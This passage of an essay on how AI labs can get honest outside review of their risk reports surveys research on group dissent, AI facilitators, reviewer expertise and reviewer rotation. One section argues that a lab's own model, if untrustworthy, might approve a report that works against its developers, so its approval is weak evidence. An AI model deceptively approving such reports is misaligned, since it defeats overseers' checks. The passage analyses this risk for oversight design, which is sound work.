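| All three prefer the same wrong applicant | 7% (2 of 28) |
| Members disagree, but all of them are wrong | 26% (12 of 46) |
| Members disagree, and one prefers the best applicant | 62% (26 of 42) |
| Everyone has all the facts | 100% (19 of 19) |

A dissenter helped even when wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 percent of the facts, while unanimous groups talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54 percent. One unanimous group mentioned no facts. Its members shared their preferences, saw that they matched, and chose the applicant they all preferred. A single dissenter helped about as much as a three-way split.

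The benefit of a mistaken dissenter is the least certain of these results. It only just reached statistical significance, and Stasser and Titus found no such benefit in 1985, when 12 percent of their divided groups and 24 percent of their united ones got the answer right. The 62 percent may also be partly due to some students being unusually good judges. The experimenters could not assign anyone to prefer the best applicant, so they had to use students who had picked that applicant despite misleading notes.

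### The case for assigning a critic anyway

A lab cannot order authentic dissent, but it can assign a critic. When a team shares a blind spot and nobody disagrees, an assigned critic is at least looking for problems. Nemeth's devil's advocates could not find any because the experimenters had scripted their arguments. An engineer assigned to the role, with two weeks and access to the test logs, might find a real flaw and would then argue from conviction.

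An assigned critic may also help people who already have doubts. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups that repeatedly decided how to divide money between two options. Groups were less inclined to stick with a losing course when their members had disagreed from the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. This is relevant to labs because people also come to accept a danger gradually, over a series of decisions, as happened with NASA's O-rings.

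The Catholic Church has used both assigned critics and sincere ones. In 1587 it began appointing a devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood, and it dropped the traditional position in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her. The Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects that the evidence still got better scrutiny. A lab can do the same with little effort by asking who already doubts the report's conclusion and inviting that person to argue against it, before it assigns anyone the role.

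### Written judgments and the pre-mortem

A lab can also ask reviewers to write down their judgments before they hear anyone else's. This prevents the first or most senior speaker from setting everyone's opinion, and it records doubts that might be lost in a meeting.

Recording verdicts alone is unlikely to be enough. In the 2006 experiment, all the students wrote down their preferences before the discussion, and the unanimous groups still did terribly. The experimenters kept the forms, so they didn't test the effect of sharing them, but sharing them in a unanimous group would only have confirmed that everyone agreed. Sharing verdicts may even do harm. A 2010 study by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt is titled *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*.

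Writing down the evidence looks more promising. The 2006 task contained 40 facts about the applicants. Each student knew 24 of them, 16 that everyone had and 8 that nobody else had. If the three members of a group had each listed everything they knew, their lists would together have covered all 40. The groups that were always right also had all 40 facts, but they saw them before forming an opinion. A team that has already chosen a favorite may read new facts with that favorite in mind. A lab could reduce this problem by having someone with no opinion yet read the lists. Real reviewers also don't receive a list of relevant facts, so they may leave out something important because it seems minor.

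In a pre-mortem, a technique popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, team members imagine that their decision has already failed and write down why. Since everyone has to find faults, nobody looks disloyal for naming one. A team writing a risk report might imagine that, a year after release, the model has helped someone with a biological weapon, and then ask which route the report overlooked. That might have led Anthropic's staff to consider the contractor platforms that its February report left out.

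The evidence for pre-mortems is thin. The experiments usually cited measured how many reasons participants produced or how much confidence they lost, which doesn't establish that a team will find the actual flaw. A team that has come to see a warning sign as normal may also omit it when listing causes of failure.

### AI models in the discussion

Language models can do some of this work during a meeting. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three strangers discussed by text chat which of three candidates to hire. In two-thirds of the groups, OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the conversation and stepped in when it rated an intervention as useful. It could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member to contribute, or argue for an alternative if the group was agreeing too fast. It had no access to the candidates' ratings or the right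 answer. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5 percent of the groups with GPT-5 and 32.6 percent of those without it.

The researchers did not test the devil's advocate messages separately, so the gain may have come from the summaries or the prompts. Groups with GPT-5 were also much more likely to reach unanimity, whether their answer was right or wrong. Since only unanimous right answers counted, part of the gain may reflect more agreement rather than better reasoning, and risk reviews already have enough agreement.

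Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*. They asked 281 groups of five to choose a host city for a sporting event. All 30 facts together favored one city, Eldoron, but each member's notes made a different city look best. Some groups had no help, some saw one message telling them to share what they knew, some had an untrained human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4o got groups to mention about three more facts than groups without help, and it raised the share of groups in which every member contributed a new fact from 39 to 61 percent. But 23 percent of the GPT-4o groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31 percent of those without help and 30 percent of those with a human facilitator, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

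Much of the problem was how groups used the facts after hearing them. If the GPT-4o groups had added up the pluses and minuses raised in their own discussions, 63 percent would have chosen Eldoron. When groups chose between the two cities, a point for or against Myloria was associated with almost twice as large a change in the odds as a point for or against Eldoron.

The two experiments used different models, tasks and group sizes, so it isn't certain why only one found a benefit. In Córdova and colleagues' study, each member's notes favored a different candidate, while Alsobay and colleagues gave all five members the same wrong favorite, Myloria. A team with a blind spot is more like the groups that all favored Myloria, whose decisions the AI facilitator did not improve.

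*How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that had facts of its own. In the study, 81 student teams did a version of the 2006 pilot task, most of them with Alex, a chatbot built on the still older GPT-3.5. When Alex had all the facts about the applicants, 68 percent of teams chose the best one, compared with 28 percent of teams without AI. When Alex had only one member's share of the facts, and so recommended the wrong applicant, 29 percent of teams chose the best one.

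Alex had some true facts that the team needed and nobody else had. The students discussed them at length but trusted this version of Alex less and mostly went back to their original preferences. All eight teams that got the right answer included someone who had preferred the best applicant from the start. The chatroom teams in Phlegar and colleagues' study had similar trouble using what a human newcomer knew. An AI reviewer that receives only the finished risk report is in an even worse position, because it has no facts that the report's writers lack.

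An AI critic might also make it easier for junior staff to disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) put 48 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", where the seniors apparently controlled part of the junior's pay. GPT-4o posted a counterargument after about every eight messages. Participants were more satisfied with the discussion and the decision than in a session without the AI, and one junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But juniors' sense of safety did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not measure whether the decisions were better. One senior admitted ignoring the AI more as the discussion went on, which often happens to devil's advocates too.

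### AI models as reviewers of the report

The models in the 2025 experiments were far weaker than current ones, which can find real errors in expert work. A current model could redo a risk report's calculations, compare each claim with the test results behind it, and list every change in wording since the last report. With access to the lab's systems, it could also check whether the safeguards described in the report are running on every platform. Such a check might have revealed that the filters were off for Anthropic's contractors, and few human reviewers would have the patience to repeat it for each new draft.

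The lab's own model is the obvious choice of AI reviewer, because no confidential material has to leave the company. But some labs argue in their risk reports that this model, or a closely related one, would not work against its developers. The model will probably approve the report if that argument is correct, and may have a reason to approve it even if the argument is wrong. Suppose the lab sees a 5 percent chance that the model is untrustworthy, and expects a trustworthy model to approve the report 90 percent of the time and an untrustworthy one 95 percent of the time. After an approval, the lab should raise its estimate to 5.3 percent, so the review gives it no reassurance.

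Even an honest model may share its makers' blind spots, because they chose its training data and decided which answers to reward. If the team also used the model to design the tests or draft the report, the report may already omit whatever the model tends to miss. A model from another company would be more independent, but using it could reveal the lab's secrets to a competitor. The lab could avoid that by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers.

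The model's criticisms can still be useful, because people can check whether a number is wrong or a platform is missing even if they don't trust the model. Its approval is much harder to check, so the lab should follow up the errors its model reports but give little weight to a finding that there are none.

### What only an outsider brings, and what an outsider may lack

None of these substitutes provides a person who formed a view of the risk outside the lab and believes it. Written judgments and pre-mortems can only collect what the lab's own people know or can imagine. An assigned critic can stop objecting when the exercise ends, and a manager can end an AI reviewer's session. An external assessor can keep pressing an objection after the meeting, and the lab doesn't control their salary or promotion.

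But an outsider from the same field as the report's writers may share their assumptions and raise few objections, whereas an assigned critic has to look for them every time. An outsider could also easily miss a gap like the disabled filters, which a written question to everyone who runs a platform might reveal in an afternoon.

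## How much must the outsider know about the subject?

People close to a subject know more about it but are also more partial. A virologist who has spent years designing biology tests can tell whether a lab's test measures what it is supposed to, but may have trained with the people who wrote it and probably shares their idea of a good test. A statistician from an insurance company has no such ties, but may not notice that the test skips the hardest step in growing a virus. Two large studies of research grants measured parts of this tradeoff and reached opposite conclusions about whether closeness makes reviewers more favorable or harsher.

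### Reviewers who favor their own field

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, relies on committees of working scientists to choose projects. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) separated these reviewers' knowledge from their preferences. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

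Good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness with quality. Li avoided this by comparing applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members. Permanent members serve for four years and write most of the initial assessments, while temporary members handle one or two applications and have less influence. To measure quality, she counted later citations to papers each applicant published on the proposed topic around the time of the review. This works even for rejected applications, because applicants for these large grants have often nearly finished the research they propose.

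An earlier version of the study, Li (2013), *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, covers 93,558 applications, roughly a quarter of which were funded. Each extra permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by about 0.7 percentage points. About 0.5 points of this was bias, since applicants gained it regardless of their proposals' quality. Gaining as much on merit would have required improving the proposal by a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees were also over 50 percent more responsive to quality when a permanent member was close to the applicant. A weak application could therefore do worse with a reviewer from its own field, who could better see its flaws.

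Li then simulated what the committees would have decided if they had treated these applicants like everyone else. In the simulation, about 2.7 percent of the applications changed status, and the funded research earned two to three percent fewer citations. The published article concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. That modest advantage is an average over thousands of ordinary decisions. A lab cares more about how often it misses something terrible, which citation counts can't measure.

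NIH rules kept an applicant's coauthors, advisers and colleagues out of the discussion and the vote. Li measured the bias that remained, which was reviewers' liking for their own kind of research. Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers exclude financial interests and personal ties but would leave this bias in place. A reviewer who builds a certain type of safety test for a living might be too easily satisfied when a lab has used one.

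### Reviewers who are hardest on their own field

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found the opposite in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They helped an American medical school run a competition for research ideas on endocrine disease, which drew 150 proposals of about six pages each. They recruited 142 of the school's most accomplished researchers to evaluate them. Some had published on the disease area, some had only co-authored papers with people who had, and some had no link to it. Each evaluator scored about 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or what the other evaluators thought.

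The researchers measured distance by comparing the standard subject keywords of each proposal with those of the evaluator's own publications. The closest evaluators gave scores about one point lower than the most distant ones, a large effect given a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The effect hardly varied with the evaluator's seniority or gender. The researchers attribute it to specialist knowledge, which people need to see why a proposal might not work but not to see what it promises.

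The study had no measure of the proposals' true quality, so it can't prove that the harsher scores were more accurate. It did find indirect signs that close experts drew finer distinctions among the best proposals. Its evaluators were all leading medical researchers at one university. The gap in expertise between a virologist and an insurance statistician is much wider than the gaps between those evaluators, and the statistician might be even more lenient, or might just be guessing.

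Reviewers whose own work was close to a proposal favored it at the NIH but marked it down at the medical school. To explain the difference, Boudreau and colleagues point out that NIH reviewers knew whose work they were judging and discussed it in committee, while their own evaluators worked alone and blind. Plausibly, knowledge makes reviewers stricter, while loyalty and self-interest make them more generous. If so, a lab's best critic is a specialist who has nothing to gain from the result and works alone at first. An employee from a distant department seems a worse choice than the label "internal outsider" suggests, because that person may go easy on the report both from knowing less about the subject and from loyalty or self-interest.

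The same experiment suggests that people who work far from a subject are no more open to strange ideas about it. The researchers measured novelty by how many of a proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel fifth of proposals got clearly lower scores, and distant evaluators marked them down as much as close ones did. Novelty wasn't randomly assigned, so the most novel ideas may really have been worse. But if risk reviewers respond to novelty as these evaluators did, insiders and outsiders alike will give less weight to unfamiliar routes to disaster.

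### What training changes

A lab can arrange training for outsiders who know too little about the subject. In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson studied how training affected inspectors at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Their data cover 14,162 inspections of drug factories by 783 inspectors between 1990 and 2003. They tracked whether an inspection produced the most serious verdict possible, a finding of bad practice for which the FDA recommends official action.

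Investigators who had taken a course on industrial sterilization were about 26 percentage points more likely to reach that verdict. Those who had taken a course on making active ingredients were about 33 points less likely to reach it, and those who had taken a course on pre-approval inspections were about 22 points less likely, though the evidence for that last effect is weaker. These estimates adjust for what each factory made and for many of the differences between investigators.

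So training doesn't always make inspectors find more problems. Someone who understands how a factory makes an active ingredient may recognise an odd-looking process as harmless, while someone who has studied sterilization knows where contamination gets in. The courses may also have taught inspectors to see things the industry's way. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows which factories really had serious problems, and the FDA didn't assign inspectors to courses at random.

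Practice also mattered. An investigator who had done ten inspections in the past 12 months was 20 percentage points more likely to report a serious violation than one who had done five. Inspections done 12 to 24 months earlier generally made no reliable difference, and Macher and colleagues suspect this is because investigators forget. An outsider who reads one lab's risk report once or twice a year would get little practice by this standard, though working across several labs would give them more.

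FDA investigators differed enormously even when enforcing the same rules. The strictest was 44 percentage points more likely than the average investigator to report a serious violation. The FDA tried to vary who inspected which factory, so companies received inconsistent verdicts and had a reason not to change anything the last inspector had approved. A lab that brings in outsiders with different backgrounds will have the same problem unless it can tell a change in the model from a change of reviewer. It should also be careful about who teaches newcomers how its tests work, because the team that wrote the tests may pass on its assumptions along with the facts.

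### When a less accurate outsider improves the average

Suppose several reviewers each estimate a risk, and the lab averages their estimates. Let s² be the variance of each reviewer's error, meaning its average squared size when the errors center on zero, and let r be the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. The average of n reviewers then has an error variance of

s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

With unrelated errors (r = 0) this comes to s²/n, and with identical errors (r = 1) it stays at s².

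With five insiders, s = 1 and r = 0.6, the average has a variance of 0.6 + 0.4/5, or 0.68. Hiring more insiders would barely help, because the variance can't fall below 0.6.

Suppose an outsider replaces one of the insiders. The outsider is less accurate, with a standard deviation of 1.5, but their errors are unrelated to the insiders' errors. The four remaining insiders contribute 4 for their own variances and 7.2 for the overlap between them (12 ordered pairs times 0.6). The outsider contributes 1.5², or 2.25. Dividing the total of 13.45 by 25 gives a variance of 0.538, which is lower than any number of insiders could achieve. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, falls by about 11 percent.

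The swap still helps even if the outsider is a good deal worse than this. The total has to stay below 17 (25 times 0.68), which leaves 5.8 for the outsider's variance, or a standard deviation of about 2.4. The table also includes a specialist from outside the lab who is as accurate as the insiders and shares some of their errors.

| Fifth reviewer | Standard deviation of error | Correlation with each insider | Variance of the average |
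|---|---|---|---|
| Another insider | 1 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Outside specialist in the same field | 1 | 0.3 | 0.584 |
| Capable stranger to the field | 1.5 | 0 | 0.538 |
| Poorly informed stranger | 2.4 | 0 | 0.68 |

These inputs are invented, and the ranking of the two middle rows depends on them. If the specialist's correlation with the insiders were 0.1, the specialist would beat the stranger (0.52). A lab could estimate the real values by having several people independently score old risk reports whose errors are now known.

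The formula also assumes that a lack of knowledge causes random error. Boudreau and colleagues checked for this and found that distant evaluators' scores were higher than those of close evaluators, but no more scattered. Averaging doesn't cancel errors that always go in the same direction, so the researchers doubt that averaging many distant judges' scores can replace using a few close ones.

### The limit of averaging

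A blind spot is an error of this type. If four insiders all underestimate a risk by the same amount b because none of them has considered some factor, adding a fifth vote from an unbiased outsider still leaves the average 0.8b too low.

Suppose the true risk is 6 on a ten-point scale, four insiders all rate it 4, and the lab will delay release if the average exceeds 5. An outsider who correctly rates it 6 raises the average to only 4.4, so the lab releases the model. If the outsider persuades one insider, the average rises to 4.8. Persuading two raises it to 5.2, and the lab delays the release. To affect the decision, the outsider therefore has to persuade insiders, or the executives have to consider the outsider's rating separately from the average.

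Choosing an outsider known to lean the opposite way from a lab's insiders cancels the insiders' bias only if the two biases are about the same size. Team B, a panel of outsiders that reassessed Soviet military power for the CIA in 1976, leaned too far towards alarm.

*When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities could revise their scores for research projects after seeing others' scores. Evaluators were more likely to lower a score after seeing a critical one than to raise it after seeing a favorable one. It made no measurable difference whether the other scores came from people in a similar field or a distant one.

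This is encouraging for an outsider who thinks a safety argument is weak, because the outsider would be giving a critical score, and an unfamiliar background need not count against it. An outsider who finds the team too cautious would have a harder time. But these evaluators were scoring other people's projects, while the people who write a risk report have their own work to defend. The newcomers in the chatroom experiment also struggled to persuade people, even when they had the decisive facts.

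### Specialists and generalists on the future of AI

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters worked on the same questions about AI. The experts specialized in AI or in other threats, such as nuclear war and pandemics, while the superforecasters were generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions on many topics. From June to October 2022, participants made forecasts, read each other's reasoning and argued in teams.

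The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, hardly brought the two groups closer. This is discouraging for any plan that relies on outsiders and insiders talking until they agree. No one yet knows which group was right, though people who study AI risk may have chosen the subject because it already worried them.

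The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, scored its shorter-term questions in 2025. Both groups had underestimated the pace of AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance by then, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. The experts had given language models a 21 to 44 percent chance of achieving the results they did on three standard tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The superforecasters had given them a 7 to 20 percent chance.

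Knowing the field helped, but not enough, and the two groups erred in the same direction despite their different training and habits of mind. Averaging their Olympiad forecasts gives about 5 percent, which is less accurate than the experts' own figure. Across all the near-term questions, including those on other subjects, the groups were about equally accurate, and the people who did well held no particular view of the long-run risk. A lab therefore couldn't use such a track record to decide whose estimate of a distant catastrophe to believe.

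A later comparison by the same institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), recruited 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. Most of the specialists expected no AI model to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. When the institute tested this with the nonprofit SecureBio, the results suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched such a team by April 2025. The specialists knew the biology, but the question also required knowledge of AI. "Specialist" is too broad a label for choosing reviewers, because most of a lab's hard questions involve at least two subjects and few people know both well.

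### Which questions need a specialist

Suppose a risk report argues that a model can't help a novice make a virus because it failed nine of ten laboratory tasks. A virologist has to judge whether those ten tasks include the steps where novices usually fail. Someone skilled at getting the best out of language models has to judge whether the testers gave the model suitable tools and enough attempts. If the report also relies on a filter to block dangerous requests, a security engineer should try to get past it. The opinion of someone without the relevant expertise would be close to worthless on any of these points, and the medical school experiment suggests it would probably be too favorable.

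An outsider who doesn't know the subject can still ask whether a model's failure on nine tasks shows that it is no help with a tenth, which might be the only one someone needs help with. They can also check whether the report's conclusion is broader than its evidence, whether its definition of "novice" changes between chapters, and whether its authors said beforehand what result would have worried them. METR's objection to how Anthropic had used a survey is partly of this type, since a reader needs little knowledge of AI to ask whether the survey answers support the claim. Lawyers, auditors and statisticians regularly do such work on subjects they have never studied.

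An outsider without specialist knowledge who checks only the logic will approve a valid argument from a false premise, while specialists may check the tests without ever asking what they are supposed to prove. The report should therefore list the factual claims that its conclusion rests on. Specialists with no stake in the result can accept or reject each claim in writing, and the outsider can then judge what follows from the accepted claims. The outsider should also be free to question the specialists, especially when they all accept a claim for the same reason.

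Some questions suit neither experts nor generalists. One of Anthropic's thresholds requires someone to estimate how fast AI research would have advanced without help from AI, and the tournament gives little reason to trust either group on the pace of progress. For such questions, the lab could collect separate estimates from both groups, show the executives the full range, and choose safeguards that would still be adequate if the most alarming estimate were correct.

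## Does it help to keep changing the reviewers?

FDA inspections of medical-device factories are close to a test of Vaughan's proposal that organisations replace their outside observers every year. The FDA inspects these factories about every two years, and sometimes it sends the same investigator as last time.

### Investigators who return to the same plant

Ball, Siemsen and Shah's *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017) covers 4,767 FDA inspections and 2,863 product recalls at 2,244 plants between 2000 and 2006. Each inspection ended with a verdict that the plant needed to do nothing, should fix some problems voluntarily, or faced official action. If inspections work, plants with good verdicts should have fewer recalls afterwards.

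The researchers compared the plants' recall hazards, meaning the rates at which recalls occur at a given moment. If one group of plants had a 20 percent higher hazard than another group of the same size, it would have about 120 recalls over a short period for every 100 in the other group. The researchers estimated such ratios with a Cox proportional hazards model, which adjusted for other differences between plants, including how many products a plant makes, how many recalls it has had recently and which company owns it.

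According to Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* (2017), among plants an FDA investigator was visiting for the first time, those with a good verdict had a 31 percent lower risk of a recall than those with a bad one. By the same investigator's second visit, this link had disappeared, so a clean report no longer helped the FDA predict recalls.

The hazard also rose with repeated visits by the same person, whatever the verdict:

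| Visit by the same investigator | Number of inspections | Recall hazard compared with a first visit |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,197 | – |
| Second | 1,285 | 21% higher |
| Third | 171 | 57% higher |

In INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), Siemsen suggests that plants may relax their standards as managers get to know the investigator. The investigators don't seem to have become more lenient overall. In the online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, returning investigators were about as likely as new ones to conclude that a plant needed official action. But their verdicts stopped matching what happened at the plants afterwards. A lab would find such a change hard to notice, because a reviewer who criticises as often as before looks just as independent.

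### Did familiarity cause the recalls?

The FDA did not assign investigators at random, so the plants that saw the same investigator again may have differed from the rest. Neither a plant's previous verdict nor its recent recalls predicted how often the same investigator returned. Plants making devices that need the FDA's strictest form of approval got about a third more visits from the same investigator, and the model adjusts for that. The effect was about the same size when the researchers compared each investigator's return visits with that investigator's own first visits, so it wasn't due to weaker investigators making more of the return visits. But the model adjusts for the company and not for the individual plant, and one company's plants can differ a lot.

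The 57 percent figure is the shakiest, because it depends on only 171 inspections. The rising hazard also comes from an analysis that the researchers added after testing their main question, which was whether verdicts predict recalls. The finding that a returning investigator's verdicts do not predict recalls therefore deserves more weight.

Recalls are also an ambiguous measure. Ball prefers them to counts of violations because companies can't easily manipulate them and because fewer violations may only mean that a plant has improved. But an investigator who knows a plant well might find defects that a stranger would miss, and so push the company into a recall. More recalls would then be a good sign. This could explain the higher hazard, but it does not easily explain why the verdicts stopped predicting anything.

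The appendix separates out the 27 percent of repeat visits in which somebody else had inspected the plant in between. Each of these returns went with a recall hazard about 40 percent lower, while each back-to-back return went with one about 21 percent higher. It is hard to believe that changing the order of inspectors cuts recalls by 40 percent, so something outside the model probably affected who went back and when. But if even part of the difference is real, a reviewer could safely return after someone else has had a turn. That would be useful to labs, since few people have the skills to review their hardest claims.

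Ball and his colleagues favor never sending an investigator back to the same plant. They estimate that this would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 percent of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel. That estimate comes from their model, not a trial, and it looks high. Second visits made up 27 percent of the inspections, and third or later visits 6 percent. If the plants were otherwise alike and the 57 percent figure applied to all third and later visits, repeat visits would add about 9 recalls to every 100 that would have happened anyway, so full rotation would prevent about 8 percent of recalls. For it to prevent 20 percent, the great majority of recalls would have to come after repeat visits.

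### Auditors who return to the same factory

Companies that buy from foreign factories often hire auditors to look for problems such as child labor and locked fire exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 of these audits, all done by one large auditing company, at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. They compared audits of the same factory at different times and allowed for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next.

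When at least one member of the audit team had been to the factory before, the team reported 6.2 violations on average instead of 6.5, or 4 percent fewer. The auditing company chose its teams mainly by language skills and availability, so it probably wasn't sending familiar auditors to the better factories. But as with the training of FDA inspectors, nobody knows whether the teams that reported fewer violations were missing problems or judging them better.

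Teams reported 0.6 fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did, which is twice the effect of a returning auditor. If the same is true of AI labs, changing the reviewers regularly would not make up for having the lab pay them.

Auditors with more years in the job reported more violations, although each extra year added less. Teams also reported about one more violation for every seven courses their best-trained member had taken. However, auditors with experience of the particular factory found slightly fewer. By this evidence, a lab's ideal reviewer is an experienced auditor who is new to the team.

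### When the law sets the date

Financial auditing offers a cleaner test because the law often forces a change at a fixed time. Without such a rule, the partner at an accounting firm who leads a company's audit might leave because the company is difficult, or stay because it is easy. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, US law has required the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit to rotate at least every five years (Lennox, *Auditor tenure and rotation*, 2014).

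Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied forced changes of audit partner in China in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014). They used data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make companies enter before publishing their accounts. Adjustments were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The new partner may notice what the predecessor missed, while the departing partner probably works harder because a successor will soon open the files. Rotation can therefore improve a review before anyone new arrives, as long as the successor gets to see the old work.

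American results are weaker. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) describes *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit-Partner Rotations and Tenure*, which uses the US audit regulator's data on 2,385 forced partner changes between 2008 and 2014. On average, audit quality did not depend on how long the partner had served. The article reports one exception: in the first two years after a change, companies were more likely to announce corrections to accounts they had already published. If those errors dated from before the change, the new partners were catching them.

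New partners also have to learn the client's business. *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality* (Litt, Sharma and colleagues, 2014) found signs of difficulty in the first year after a change of partner at the four largest accounting firms, and for at least three years at other firms. The difficulties appeared greater in small offices and among auditors who did not specialise in the client's industry. Three years is more than half of a five-year term, so some of these partners would spend most of their term learning the client's business.

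A new partner also works for the same firm as the old one, with the same staff, methods and fees. Zvi Singer and Jing Zhang doubt that changing the partner is a sufficient substitute for changing the firm (CPA Practice Advisor, 2018). But when Congress's audit office studied forcing companies to change firms in 2003, it was sceptical and thought there might be more efficient remedies. A lab faces the same choice if its external assessor is an organisation like METR. Replacing one METR employee with another brings in a new person but leaves METR's methods and assumptions in place.

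Some audit partners return to a former client after a compulsory break. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* reports that this was more likely when the client had larger audit adjustments just before the break ended, and that returning partners treated their former clients more favorably. This seems to conflict with the FDA data, where an investigator's return after a gap was associated with fewer recalls. But the FDA chooses its own investigators, whereas a company that has just had a harsh audit may be able to ask for its old partner back. Labs should not be able to request a former reviewer.

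### Two supervisors taking turns

A lab could also alternate between two reviewers, such as an external organisation one year and an internal team the next. Most American banks with a state charter have been examined this way since the mid-1990s, with a state agency and a federal agency taking turns every 12 or 18 months. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, tracked the banks' ratings from 1996 to 2010. Because the schedule was fixed in advance, a bank could not pick the more lenient agency, and a bank's troubles could not bring in the stricter one. Any consistent difference in the ratings therefore came from the agencies.

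Both agencies used the same scale, from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest. Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades but 45 percent of the upgrades. On average, a bank's rating got slightly worse after a federal examination and partly recovered after the next state one. Banks also reported more bad loans while a federal agency was in charge.

This evidence is about whom the examiner works for rather than the effect of new reviewers, because both agencies kept returning to the same banks. The researchers partly blame the state agencies' leniency on a lack of money and skilled staff. But state agencies were also more lenient where unemployment was high, apparently because they cared about the local economy. Internal outsiders at a lab may be lenient for a similar reason.

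Alternation seems to have weakened supervision. Before it began, the two agencies had overseen each bank at the same time. Afterwards, ratings became more favorable than those of similar banks whose supervision had not changed. The better a bank's state ratings had been relative to its federal ones, the more likely the bank was to end up in severe trouble. The likelihood was about 40 percent higher for each standard deviation of the gap.

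A lab with one strict reviewer would therefore probably be worse off if it alternated that reviewer with a lenient one. It would do better to use both each time. A predictable schedule also gives the people under review a chance to prepare. The researchers found some signs that banks adjusted their figures in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived, and a lab could more easily schedule its riskiest release for the lenient reviewer's year.

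### What teams lose when their members change

Research on teams, however, suggests that keeping the same people together improves their work. *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (Huckman and Staats, 2013) describes a study of 1,004 projects at Wipro, an Indian software company. The researchers measured each team's familiarity by counting how often its members had worked together in the previous three years, adjusted for team size. When familiarity was 50 percent higher, the software had 19 percent fewer defects and deviation from the budget was 30 percent smaller. Familiarity also predicted performance better than the individual members' or their manager's experience did.

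People who have worked together know who knows what and when to speak up. This fits Gruenfeld and colleagues' finding that acquaintances are better at pooling scattered clues. In a second study at Wipro, teams whose members had more varied experience generally performed worse, but teams whose members had often worked together could use the variety to improve. A reviewer from another discipline may therefore need more time with a team than a specialist does, so frequent replacement may do the most harm when reviewers differ most from the insiders.

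Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Managers may keep a team together because it already performs well. Huckman and Staats also report that familiar audit and consulting teams performed 10 percent better, but clients judged the performance, and a company can be pleased with an audit that isn't strict. They note that most of the research covers fairly routine work, that new voices may matter more in creative tasks, and that people who work together for too long can become stale. In professional basketball, familiar teams threw fewer bad passes, but teams with too much familiarity made more errors.

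According to Huckman and Staats, 73 percent of commercial aviation incidents happen on a crew's first day of flying together. The figure probably comes from a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) study of 36 major accidents and one incident between 1978 and 1990, all of them cases in which the board had cited the crew. The NTSB recorded, among other things, whether the captain and first officer were on their first day together.

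The 73 percent figure means little unless we know how much of their flying crews do on their first day together. If crews stayed together for three days, a third of their flying days would be first days, and a first day would be about five times as risky as a later one. If most crews flew together for only a day, 73 percent would be unremarkable. A NASA study that Huckman and Staats cite is more convincing because it compared crews directly. Even though they were tired, crews who knew each other made about half as many errors as rested crews who did not.

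### How much turnover is too much?

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the organisational theorist James March showed how both sets of findings could be right. In his computer simulation, the world consists of 30 questions, each with a right answer. An organisation has 50 members, who start with a random mix of right answers, wrong answers and no opinion. The organisation's official beliefs, which March calls its code, start out blank.

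In each round, members adopt some of the code's beliefs, and the code moves towards the majority view of those members who currently have more correct beliefs than the code contains. Knowledge grows at first, but learning stops once everybody agrees with the code. Any errors that remain are blind spots, questions that everyone has got wrong.

March then replaced some members in each round with newcomers who held random beliefs. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but the code already contained most of what the departing members knew. A newcomer who learned most of the code and kept a few correct beliefs of their own could improve it.

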